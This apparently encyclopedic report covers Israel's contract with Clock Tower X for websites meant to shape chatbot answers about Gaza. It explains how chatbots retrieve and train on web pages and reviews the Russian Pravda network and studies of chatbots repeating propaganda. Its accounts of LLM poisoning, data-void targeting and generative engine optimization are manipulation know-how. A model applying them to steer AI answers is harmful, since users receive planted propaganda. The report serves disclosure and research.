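# Israel's Clock Tower X campaign to influence AI chatbot answers about Gaza

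## How chatbots find and use information from the web

Clock Tower X is an American firm that publishes a group of websites, the Clock Tower network, on behalf of the State of Israel. Its owner, Brad Parscale, was a campaign manager for Donald Trump in the 2020 election. On 28 July 2026, Drop Site News reported in *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* that the firm had made the sites mainly for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month. A $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government pays for them and for other publicity. Disinformation experts who reviewed the outlet's analysis of chatbot answers and training data thought the effort was working.

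A web page can get into a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval, and what "working" means depends on which. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce language from a large body of text, called training data. A page in the training data can shape the model before anyone uses it. In retrieval, the chatbot finds the page through a live search while it answers a question. Drop Site's headline refers to training, but its analysis covered both.

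### Training

AI companies collect text that may be used for training with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses ClaudeBot. Both companies run other crawlers for search. A site owner can allow one kind and refuse the other in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. If a site allows both kinds, OpenAI may use a single visit for both search and training. Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for Google Search, and a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, lets site owners control whether Google uses those pages in its chatbot, Gemini.

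Developers can also start from pages that others have collected. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, offers a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages and adds three to five billion a month. AI developers widely use it as raw material for training data. Three hundred blog posts would make up about one page in a billion of that archive. That may be negligible for a broad subject, but on a narrow subject that few other pages discuss, the same posts could be a large share of what a model has to learn from.

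The next step is filtering. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, the company runs all its datasets through quality filters, some of them hand-written rules and others models that sort good text from bad. Another filter removes text likely to make the chatbot break the company's policies. Google then trains smaller models on different mixtures of text to choose the final mixture, and gives some kinds of text more weight towards the end of training. A page can drop out at any of these points, and people outside the company would normally have no way of knowing.

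A model learns by predicting the next word. In Google's example, a trained model rates "jelly" as more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and". Over an enormous number of such predictions, the model adjusts its internal numbers until they capture patterns in the text, but it does not store the pages or their addresses. A chatbot answering from training alone shows no source because it has no record of which pages contributed to a given sentence.

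Companies then refine the model in post-training. They train it on selected examples of good answers, then reward it for the kinds of answers human raters prefer. This stage is especially relevant to political topics. Google wants Gemini to offer several perspectives on subjective questions, but acknowledges that a model trained on the public internet may absorb only one side of a controversy. Post-training can soften or hide what a model learned from its training data, so a page's presence in that data does not determine what the chatbot will write.

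### Retrieval

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date and doesn't cover later events, and its answers are sometimes false but confidently worded. Companies added web search to address both problems. They keep most details of how the search works secret, but their help pages outline the process, and Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified some of the details by experiment in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*.

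A chatbot first determines whether to search the web. According to Microsoft (2026), the consumer version of its chatbot, Copilot, filters a question for harmful content and then determines whether the answer needs material from the web.

If a chatbot searches the web, it first turns the user's question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, a narrower query about one drug and a conference. The user's location and saved memories can also change the wording. In workplace versions of Copilot, Microsoft lets users see the exact query sent to Bing, its search engine. Anyone trying to get a page in front of a chatbot therefore has to target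 these queries rather than the user's original wording. Two people who ask about the same event in different words may set off the same search, and a loaded question may become a neutral query, or the reverse.

The queries then go either to an index or to the live web. An index is a store of pages that a crawler collected earlier, so it is only as current as its last update. The company either builds the index itself or gets it from a search engine such as Google, Bing or Brave. With the live web, a program fetches the page when the user asks the question.

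The system selects which search results the model will read. OpenAI ranks results by several factors meant to favor relevant and reliable information, and does not guarantee any site a place. Microsoft's Copilot works from high-ranking pages. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that on Claude's developer platform, the model can write code to filter search results before they reach it. A page that ranks poorly at this stage has no effect on the answer.

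The model then writes its answer using both the selected text and what it learned in training. Google lists several possible errors: the query may be wrong, the model may misinterpret the results, or it may misuse them in the answer.

The last step is citation, in which the chatbot lists web pages as sources. According to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, Claude includes citations in every response that uses search. But Google says in *View related sources from Gemini Apps* that some Gemini answers have no links, and that the links Gemini does provide may lead to content that is only related to parts of the answer.

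To test this chain from the outside, Seiden and colleagues put up 20 websites, each with ten blanks for details such as a person's hometown or favorite food. They filled in the blanks differently for every program that collected a page, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If one program had received "New York" and another "Los Angeles", a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had evidently got its text through the second program. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received, sometimes contrary to what the companies disclose about their methods. Being in an ordinary search engine's index can therefore be enough for a page to reach a chatbot's answer.

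### Speed, visibility and correction

A new page can appear in a chatbot's answer through retrieval as soon as a search index includes it or the chatbot fetches it live. Training takes longer to have an effect, because a crawler has to collect the page, the page has to pass the filters, and a company has to train and release a new model. The effect of training also lasts longer, because a model retains what it learned for as long as people use it, including in conversations without a web search, while a retrieved page affects only the conversation in which it came up.

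Users can open an unfamiliar site cited under an answer, look for the publisher's name and discount the site. They can't do this when material influenced the answer through training, because there is no citation to open.

Companies can also correct retrieval more easily than training data. An AI company that learns of a misleading site can drop it from its search index or rank it lower without changing the model. Programmers who use Claude's search tool can set lists of domains for their own products. A company can't simply delete a site from a model that has already trained on it. It can keep the site out of the data for its next model, or use post-training to steer the current one away from a particular claim, but both take work. If a site's owner blocks ClaudeBot, Anthropic treats that as a signal to exclude the site's future material, but this doesn't remove copies collected earlier.

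A site can keep appearing in chatbots' answers after its publisher has shut it down. Seiden and colleagues found that once an index holds a page, refusing crawlers or taking the whole site offline mostly fails to keep its content out of answers, because the chatbot companies or the search engines they rely on still have copies. OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to adjust after a site opts out. The finding is about chatbots in general and does not show that OpenAI breaks this rule.

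### Which chatbots search by default

All five of the best-known consumer chatbots now search the web without being specifically asked to, with one qualification for older versions of Claude. Perplexity, which describes its product as a search engine, searches for every question. The others search when the system rates a search as useful. The clearest statement of this for Gemini is in *Gemini*, a practitioner's web guide from outside Google, which describes the model as deciding question by question whether to search.

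| Chatbot | Search by default | Sources the user sees | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, when a question would benefit from current information; the user can also force a search | Citations in answers that use search | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Claude | Yes in the new version, "when it helps"; the older version has a switch in the chat menu | Citations in every answer that uses search | Anthropic, October 2026 |
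| Gemini | Yes, when the model rates current information as necessary, through Google Search | Links with some answers | Google and *Gemini*, October 2026 |
| Copilot (consumer) | Yes, when the system rates web material as necessary | Links below answers that use search | Microsoft, November 2026 |
| Perplexity | Yes, for every question | Citations in every answer | Perplexity, April 2026 |

Perplexity doesn't build foundation models (the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on), so its crawler collects pages for search, not for pre-training. But it answers questions with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so its answers can also draw on whatever those models absorbed in training.

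On workplace accounts, an employer can switch off search in ChatGPT. The chatbot then will not search even if an employee asks it to, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Some organizations use a version that draws only on pages OpenAI has already stored, as described in the company's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. On Claude's team and enterprise plans, an owner has to enable search first. Programmers who query a Claude model directly through Anthropic's API get no search unless they add it. These settings affect tests of whether a website influences chatbots, because the same question to the same model can test retrieval in one setting and only training in another. A test that does not record the setting is hard to interpret.

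### GEO, LLM poisoning, data voids and FARA

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve and cite them. It is the successor to search engine optimization, which aims to get pages to rank high on Google, and ordinary businesses use it. AI companies recommend some of these techniques themselves. OpenAI, for example, advises site owners who want to appear in ChatGPT's search to allow its search crawler. The techniques work the same way for accurate and misleading pages.

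Strictly, LLM poisoning means placing text where models will be trained on it, to change their behavior. Drop Site News used the term more loosely for Parscale's whole aim of influencing AI, including through retrieval. That looser use makes it easy to mistake a citation in a chatbot's answer for proof that someone has altered the model. A citation is evidence that the chatbot retrieved a source, but readers can't tell from it what was in the training data.

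A data void is a question that few good pages address, so a weak source can rank high in search results. Thousands of news reports and reference works cover how the war in Gaza began, but a page built to answer a question about a little-known organization or a disputed incident may have hardly any competition. Google also uses the term for subjects with too little reliable text in the training data for a model to learn from. A publisher with modest means has its best chance of influencing a chatbot's answers in these gaps, whether its pages reach the chatbot through search or through training.

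The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires people and firms that do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label the material they distribute. Outsiders know who pays for the Clock Tower network because of such filings. Sludge used federal filings in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) to report that Israel's foreign ministry had hired Clock Tower X. However, the label is on the web page, and a chatbot that paraphrases the page may leave it out.

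### Archived, retrieved, cited, changed

Four things can happen to a page from the network, and each needs its own kind of proof.

An archive such as Common Crawl may hold a copy of the page. This is the easiest possibility to check, because anyone can search Common Crawl's index. A copy there shows that the page was available to developers who train on the archive, but not whether any of them kept it after filtering or whether a model learned anything from it.

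A chatbot may retrieve the page, which means its search returns the page for the model to use. Outsiders seldom see this directly. A site's owner has visitor logs, but Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, and a chatbot that uses a stored copy doesn't have to visit the site.

A chatbot may cite the page. Any user can see the citation and save a screenshot, which is probably why citations figure so heavily in reporting on the subject. But a citation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the chatbot may use the page to support one harmless clause in a long answer, present its content as the Israeli government's view, or mention it in order to dispute it.

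Finally, the page may lead the chatbot to tell the user something it would not otherwise have written. Proving this requires asking the same chatbot the same question with the page available and with it excluded, and repeating both tests many times because an LLM's answers vary. Seiden and colleagues could trace their invented details with some confidence because the details were unique to each visitor. Claims about Gaza are much harder to trace. An argument on a Clock Tower site may also appear in official Israeli statements and newspaper columns, and a chatbot that repeats it could have picked it up from any of them. A missing citation does not rule out influence either, because a page that affected the answer through training would not appear in the list of sources.

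## Earlier state-backed efforts to reach chatbot answers

When Israel hired Clock Tower X in the second half of 2025, the best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web was Russian. Researchers already disagreed about whether it worked. In tests published since then, the share of answers that repeated Russian claims has ranged from under 10% to about 70%, largely because their questions were about different things.

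### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material from Telegram channels and state outlets such as RT and TASS, translate it automatically and republish it for audiences around the world. The sites publish nothing original. The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. *The Pravda Network*, an investigation by the American research group DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First, linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

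The most widely quoted figures for the network's size come from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains. The project estimated their output by counting what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The average was 213 articles, which for the whole network comes to about 20,000 every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because output varied widely, from three articles on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, more than half of the sample's total. The project thinks the true figure is higher because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

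The network's sites have very few readers. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, gave an average of 955 unique visitors a month for one of the English-language sites and 1,006 for a site about NATO, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT's website. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The sites also have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, and readers who want Russian state news can get it directly from RT.

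The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and audience that the operators may have built the network for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", another name for LLM poisoning. It also considered two other explanations, that the operators may want to put as much pro-Russian material online as they can, or that they may hope readers will be more likely to believe a claim they see on several sites.

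There is some evidence of intent. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces Russian propaganda, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists were thinking about chatbots, but it doesn't show what Pravda's operators intended, because Dougan was known for a different operation, a set of fake local news sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later reported Pravda pages in Common Crawl, but in early 2025 the debate was mostly about chatbots' answers.

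### NewsGuard's test

In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

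One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots said as fact that he had, often with links to Pravda articles.

The test showed that chatbots often failed when users put these claims to them, but it is weaker evidence about the Pravda network itself. Only 56 answers, about 12%, linked to the network's false stories, covering 92 different articles in total. NewsGuard nevertheless wrote that 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", which its own numbers do not support. Because the network copies everything it publishes from other sources, a chatbot could also have found the claims there.

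NewsGuard acknowledged that blocking Pravda's sites would not get rid of the claims. In a second round of testing in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now with links to other propaganda sites, according to Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, and the article also promotes a NewsGuard product for AI companies meant to catch such claims.

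### Lower rates, and the data void explanation

On 22 April 2025, four researchers put some of the same claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), appeared that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about broad claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure details in Pravda articles. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, to allow for random variation, and collected 416 answers.

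Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), and in 30 of those the chatbot did not use them to support the claim. But the warnings in those 30 answers were often weak. Ten treated Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attributed the Pravda links to data voids. They argued that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but none of the 96 answers to the broad questions cited Pravda. According to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, no chatbot cited the network when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. When the researchers changed the country to Armenia, Copilot cited it in all eight of its answers.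 Obscure details did not always produce Pravda links, however. None appeared in answers to a question about two dozen CIA laboratories on Ukraine's border with Russia.

This is good evidence about retrieval but weaker evidence about training, which leaves no links to count. The low rate of false answers is evidence against a large training effect, at least for these claims and these four chatbots. The study was preliminary by its own description and could not fully rule out that the models hallucinated some of the false answers.

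A data void does not rule out manipulation, since a publisher can look for one and fill it on purpose. The researchers doubted that Pravda was doing this, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That argument would not apply to a publisher that chose its subjects to fill such gaps.

NewsGuard's account is closer to this than the gap between 33% and 5% suggests. Sadeghi wrote that chatbots generally do well on events that major media have covered in several languages. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did much worse on a Russian state media report that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a missile strike in Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so before the story appeared there was almost nothing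 online under that name to contradict it. Other testers similarly found chatbots especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages to draw on.

### Why the choice of questions matters so much

The rate at which a chatbot cites Pravda can depend heavily on the questions asked. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot cited Pravda in every answer to three of the questions, half of its answers to a fourth and none of its answers to the other nine. Its overall rate was 27%, but it would have been 100% if the researchers had asked only the first three questions and zero if they had asked only the broad ones.

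The wording of a question can also affect the answer. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which invites the chatbot to supply a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published a small informal check that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected the claim. Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested the effect of wording more systematically in *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. Kremlin-attributed sources appeared in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions about Ukraine, and in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

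Researchers also score answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They criticized NewsGuard for counting a claim as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged it. That is fair for answers with a caveat, but NewsGuard counted outright refutations separately.

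Tests in 2026 used newer models but still produced very different results. Demos, a British think tank, analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported better results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

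The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The Index chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, such as the supposed Russian capture of the village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and warned that no one had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about a third of all its answers.

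*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest test. Their system generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Under 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was even lower for questions based on ordinary news. When the models gave the Kremlin's view of an event, they challenged it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier tests exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small.

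| Test | Source of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each in three wordings | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, from well-known to obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
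| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, often with a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

Sample size alone can't explain the differences, however. A larger sample makes an average more precise but not relevant to every subject, and a few data voids would barely change an average over 6,000 questions. Greene and Shapiro's figures are the better guide to what someone reading about the war in Ukraine is likely to see, while GDI's are closer to a worst case. The worst case may be the more useful guide for a publisher trying to influence chatbots, because the publisher chooses which questions to write pages for. Only the AI companies can know how often real users ask such questions.

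GDI also tested whether particular sites changed Claude's answers. It ran Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but blocking the sites did not stop Claude from agreeing with contested claims. GDI found that Claude's web searches sometimes produced no citations, so counting links would have missed some of its sources.

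### The complaint about Al Jazeera

Israel's supporters worried instead that chatbots already relied on sources hostile to Israel, a complaint Parscale has also made. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, published an early version of this complaint in September 2025, in *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*. It reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity relied heavily on Al Jazeera, the Qatar-funded news network, when they answered questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

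The Free Beacon got this result largely by asking the chatbots which sources they used. ChatGPT listed Al Jazeera and Reuters as "very frequent" sources, its top group for the past month, ahead of the Associated Press and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Perplexity listed Al Jazeera first. Gemini's list of reliable sources included Al Jazeera and two outlets very critical of Israel, +972 Magazine and Mondoweiss. When the Free Beacon asked Gemini why it had left out pro-Israel organizations, the chatbot said they mainly did advocacy, not journalism.

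These replies are evidence of how the chatbots describe news sources to users. If Gemini describes Mondoweiss as reliable and pro-Israel groups as advocates, its users get a judgment many of Israel's supporters would dispute, whatever Gemini cites elsewhere. But the replies can't show how often a chatbot cites Al Jazeera. An LLM has no record of the sources in other people's conversations, so ChatGPT's "rough breakdown" of the past month was plausible-sounding text rather than a count. The wording of the question can also affect which sources a chatbot lists.

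The Free Beacon also suggested that reliance on outlets like Al Jazeera may explain the chatbots' answers about genocide and famine in Gaza, but its examples do not establish this. Gemini's answer on famine, for instance, referred to humanitarian organizations and UN bodies, whose findings it could have found in many other places.

### The Foundation for Defense of Democracies study

Six months later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) published a count. FDD is a Washington policy institute that describes itself as nonpartisan, takes a hard line on Iran, Russia and China, and generally supports Israel. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with about 180 questions on the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest were versions slanted towards one side or the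 other. Every question ended with the instruction "Cite your sources." The researchers used the ordinary chat interfaces between 1 October and 12 November 2025, starting a new conversation for each question.

Media that FDD classed as state-aligned appeared in 57% of the answers. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source overall, with 228 citations, after Wikipedia and the US Congress's website. It appeared in answers to 70% of the neutral Gaza questions and 65% of the Gaza questions slanted towards Israel. Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency appeared in answers to 37% of the Gaza questions. Pravda and TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions on Ukraine.

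These figures support the Free Beacon's main complaint that chatbots cited Al Jazeera very often on Gaza in late 2025. However, Siskind's overall rate of 52% for Al Jazeera seems to count a question if any one of the three chatbots cited it, which makes the rate look higher than it would for a person using one chatbot. The 228 citations are too few to be 52% of the roughly 540 answers that three chatbots would give to 180 questions. The results also depended on how the researchers accessed the models. When they sent the neutral Gaza questions through the companies' programming interfaces, Al Jazeera's rate fell from 70% to 45% and Anadolu's citations fell from 14 to two. Siskind had no definite explanation for the gap.

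The study measured citations, not bias in the answers, and Siskind found that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to. In one case, ChatGPT cited an Al Jazeera article whose headline said 70% of Gaza was no-go zones, but it did not adopt that figure and said that more than 50% was under Israeli control. Siskind saw this difference as a danger because users who click through to check an answer will find more partisan material.

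Siskind attributes the pattern to access. Al Jazeera publishes a large amount of free material and allows AI crawlers to read it, while many Western newspapers have paywalls or block the crawlers. The study calls this successful GEO, though it offers no evidence that Al Jazeera designed its pages for chatbots. Al Jazeera had also been building its online archive since 2006. A new group of websites could offer the same open access immediately, but it would lack the two decades of reporting and would have to compete with that archive on heavily covered questions about Gaza.

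FDD treats the citations as a national security threat. It wants AI companies to keep lists of state-aligned media, label those sources and rank them lower. It also wants the US government to require chatbot vendors to show how their systems choose citations. FDD's experts classified the sources by hand, based on government funding, editorial independence and press freedom. Their list includes Chinese embassies, the Kremlin's website and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, but no Israeli outlet or government body, so the 57% figure doesn't measure whether chatbots favored one side's official sources over the other's. By FDD's criteria of funding and editorial control, websites that a contractor publishes on behalf of the State of Israel would also belong on the list.

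## The contract with Clock Tower X, from August 2025

Clock Tower X files its agreements to work for Israel under FARA registration number 7649. The widely quoted figure of $46.5 million is the sum of three agreements. The latest, which accounts for about two thirds of that sum, is with Havas, a French advertising group that works for the Israeli government. Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed it in an exhibit of 7 June 2026. The exhibit lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, totalling $31.5 million.

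The exhibit gives very little detail about the work. The firm describes it as strategic communications, planning and media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, and elsewhere on the form adds only "Activities consistent with the registration". Every payment in the schedule is labelled "Digital Advertising", and there is no mention of chatbots or websites. The agreement is dated 2 June, two months after the schedule begins, so $9 million of the money was for April and May, which had already passed. The first agreement, from 2025, gives much more detail about what Israel was buying.

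### From the foreign ministry to Clock Tower X

Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, first reported the contract in late September 2025. The institute is a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy. According to the magazine, Israel's foreign ministry works through the Government Advertising Agency (LAPAM), which uses Havas, and Havas hired Clock Tower X. Clock Tower X's main contact is Eran Shayovich, the ministry's chief of staff, who runs Project 545, a public diplomacy program named after the 545 million shekels (about $150 million) that Israel set aside for it in late 2024.

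The June exhibit confirms most of this chain. It lists Havas Media Network as the client and the State of Israel as Havas's client, and the payment schedule is on the letterhead of Havas's German branch in Frankfurt. It does not mention LAPAM, but other firms' filings put the agency in the same position. Targeted Communications, which pitches stories to American media for Israel, lists its client as "LAPAM (through Havas Media Group USA LLC)" in an exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Piro, a firm with a separate contract, also works in connection with LAPAM, according to The Jerusalem Post.

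Havas began working for the Israeli government well before the war in Gaza, at first mainly to promote tourism. It has earned more than $100 million from Israel since 2018, according to a tally by the newspaper Haaretz cited in *The Eighth Front*, the Quincy Institute's critical study of Israeli influence work in the United States. An anonymous Havas employee told the institute that Israel needed a middleman with creative agencies and media contacts. Since 2024 Havas has hired seven firms that registered under FARA for this work. Clock Tower X's filings show what Havas pays the firm but not what Israel pays Havas, so any commission Havas takes would be in addition to the $46.5 million.

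### When the contract began

Reports date the contract to either August or September 2025. Responsible Statecraft found that Clock Tower X drafted it on 27 August, which is probably why some later coverage says August. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) gives 8 September as the signing date. The article is a weak source because it is unsigned and its publisher used Claude to research and draft it, but the date is consistent with FARA, which gives an agent ten days to register. Clock Tower X registered on 18 September, ten days after that date. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, also says it filed on 18 September.

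The drafting date indicates that Israel was arranging to hire Parscale's firm before the bad publicity about SKDK, a public relations firm with ties to the Democratic Party. Israel had employed SKDK since April 2025 on a $600,000 contract that included a program of automated accounts to amplify pro-Israel posts. Sludge exposed the program on 15 September, and SKDK announced the next day that it was ending the contract, though it denied having done any bot work. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) presented Clock Tower X and two other new firms as Israel's next move after that backlash, but the draft is 19 days older than Sludge's story, and SKDK had ended its FARA registration for Israel on 29 August.

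### What the firm agreed to do

The first agreement ran until 31 December 2025 and mostly covered producing and distributing content. Each month Clock Tower X had to make at least 100 "root creative assets", such as videos, graphics, audio and written pieces, and 5,000 variants of them. At least 80% had to suit Gen Z (people born roughly between 1997 and 2012) on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The firm also had 30 days to deliver a research report on culture, demographics and sentiment.

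It also promised at least 50 million paid impressions a month. An impression is one display of an ad, whether or not anyone pays attention to it. According to Shaw, the average price had to be under $2 per thousand, so the minimum would have cost less than $100,000 a month, or under 7% of the $1.5 million monthly fee.

The chatbot work appears in a single clause, which calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) is the type of LLM behind ChatGPT, but here it evidently means chatbots in general. "Framing" presumably means how an answer presents its subject, such as whether a chatbot describes an Israeli operation mainly as self-defense or mainly in terms of civilian deaths. The wording covers both training and retrieval. Unlike the terms on videos and impressions, the clause sets no numerical target, so it is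 hard to tell how Clock Tower X would prove it had delivered.

The contract also includes monthly search optimization with MarketBrew AI, a program that predicts how search engines will rank pages, to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives". Parscale's firm is an investor in Market Brew, which makes the program, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The contract also calls for pro-Israel messages in the programs and websites of Salem Media, a conservative Christian media group where Parscale is chief strategy officer.

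The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reported in March 2026 that the contract measures the firm's performance partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. This is a much harder standard to meet than impressions, because the firm would have to know what people thought of Israel before and after they saw its material, and ideally compare them with similar people who had not seen it. Chatbot users are especially hard to include because nobody outside the AI company knows who received an answer that drew on one of the sites.

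Parscale confirmed to the Examiner that the sites were meant to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He rejected the term "foreign influence campaign" and said the filings disclosed everything. According to the Quincy Institute, which quotes it, the chatbot clause also appears in the exhibit that the firm filed with its second agreement on 26 December 2025.

### How much Israel has paid

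The first agreement was worth $6 million, or $1.5 million a month for four months. Clock Tower X was also supposed to contribute matching funds, an unusual promise for a contractor. Later accounts of its spending show no sign that it did, since the firm passed on less money than it received.

Most of the confusion about the total comes from the second agreement. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* described it as an increase in the contract from $6 million to $9 million. The Examiner described a lump sum of $6 million plus an advertising budget of $3 million. Before the June agreement, Israel had committed $9 million if this sum replaced the original $6 million, or $15 million if it was new money.

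The evidence favors $15 million. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) reported from a FARA filing in May that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas. The $31.5 million in the June schedule plus $15 million also equals the $46.5 million total in the Quincy Institute's study. Axios's April figure of $9 million paid by Israel was therefore probably too low, perhaps because it left out the first agreement.

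| Date | Agreement or payment | Amount | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First agreement: four months at $1.5 million | $6 million | Contract value | Shaw |
| 26 December 2025 | Second agreement: $6 million plus $3 million for advertising | $9 million | Contract value | Washington Examiner |
| 25 April 2026 | Total paid so far, probably an undercount | $9 million | Sum paid | Axios |
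| 28 May 2026 | Total received from Havas so far | Over $15 million | Sum paid | The Intercept |
| 2 June 2026 | Third agreement: seven months at $4.5 million | $31.5 million | Contract value | Clock Tower X |
| June 2026 | All three agreements | $46.5 million | Contract value | Quincy Institute |

Havas agreed to pay $46.5 million in total and, according to the latest known figure, had paid $15 million. If Havas kept to the schedule, it would have paid the rest by the end of October 2026, but only a later statement of Clock Tower X's receipts could confirm that. The three agreements cover about 14 months, from September 2025 to October 2026, although the Quincy Institute describes the total as covering one year. The June agreement tripled the original rate of $1.5 million a month, but some reports have kept using the old rate.

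### The share for chatbots

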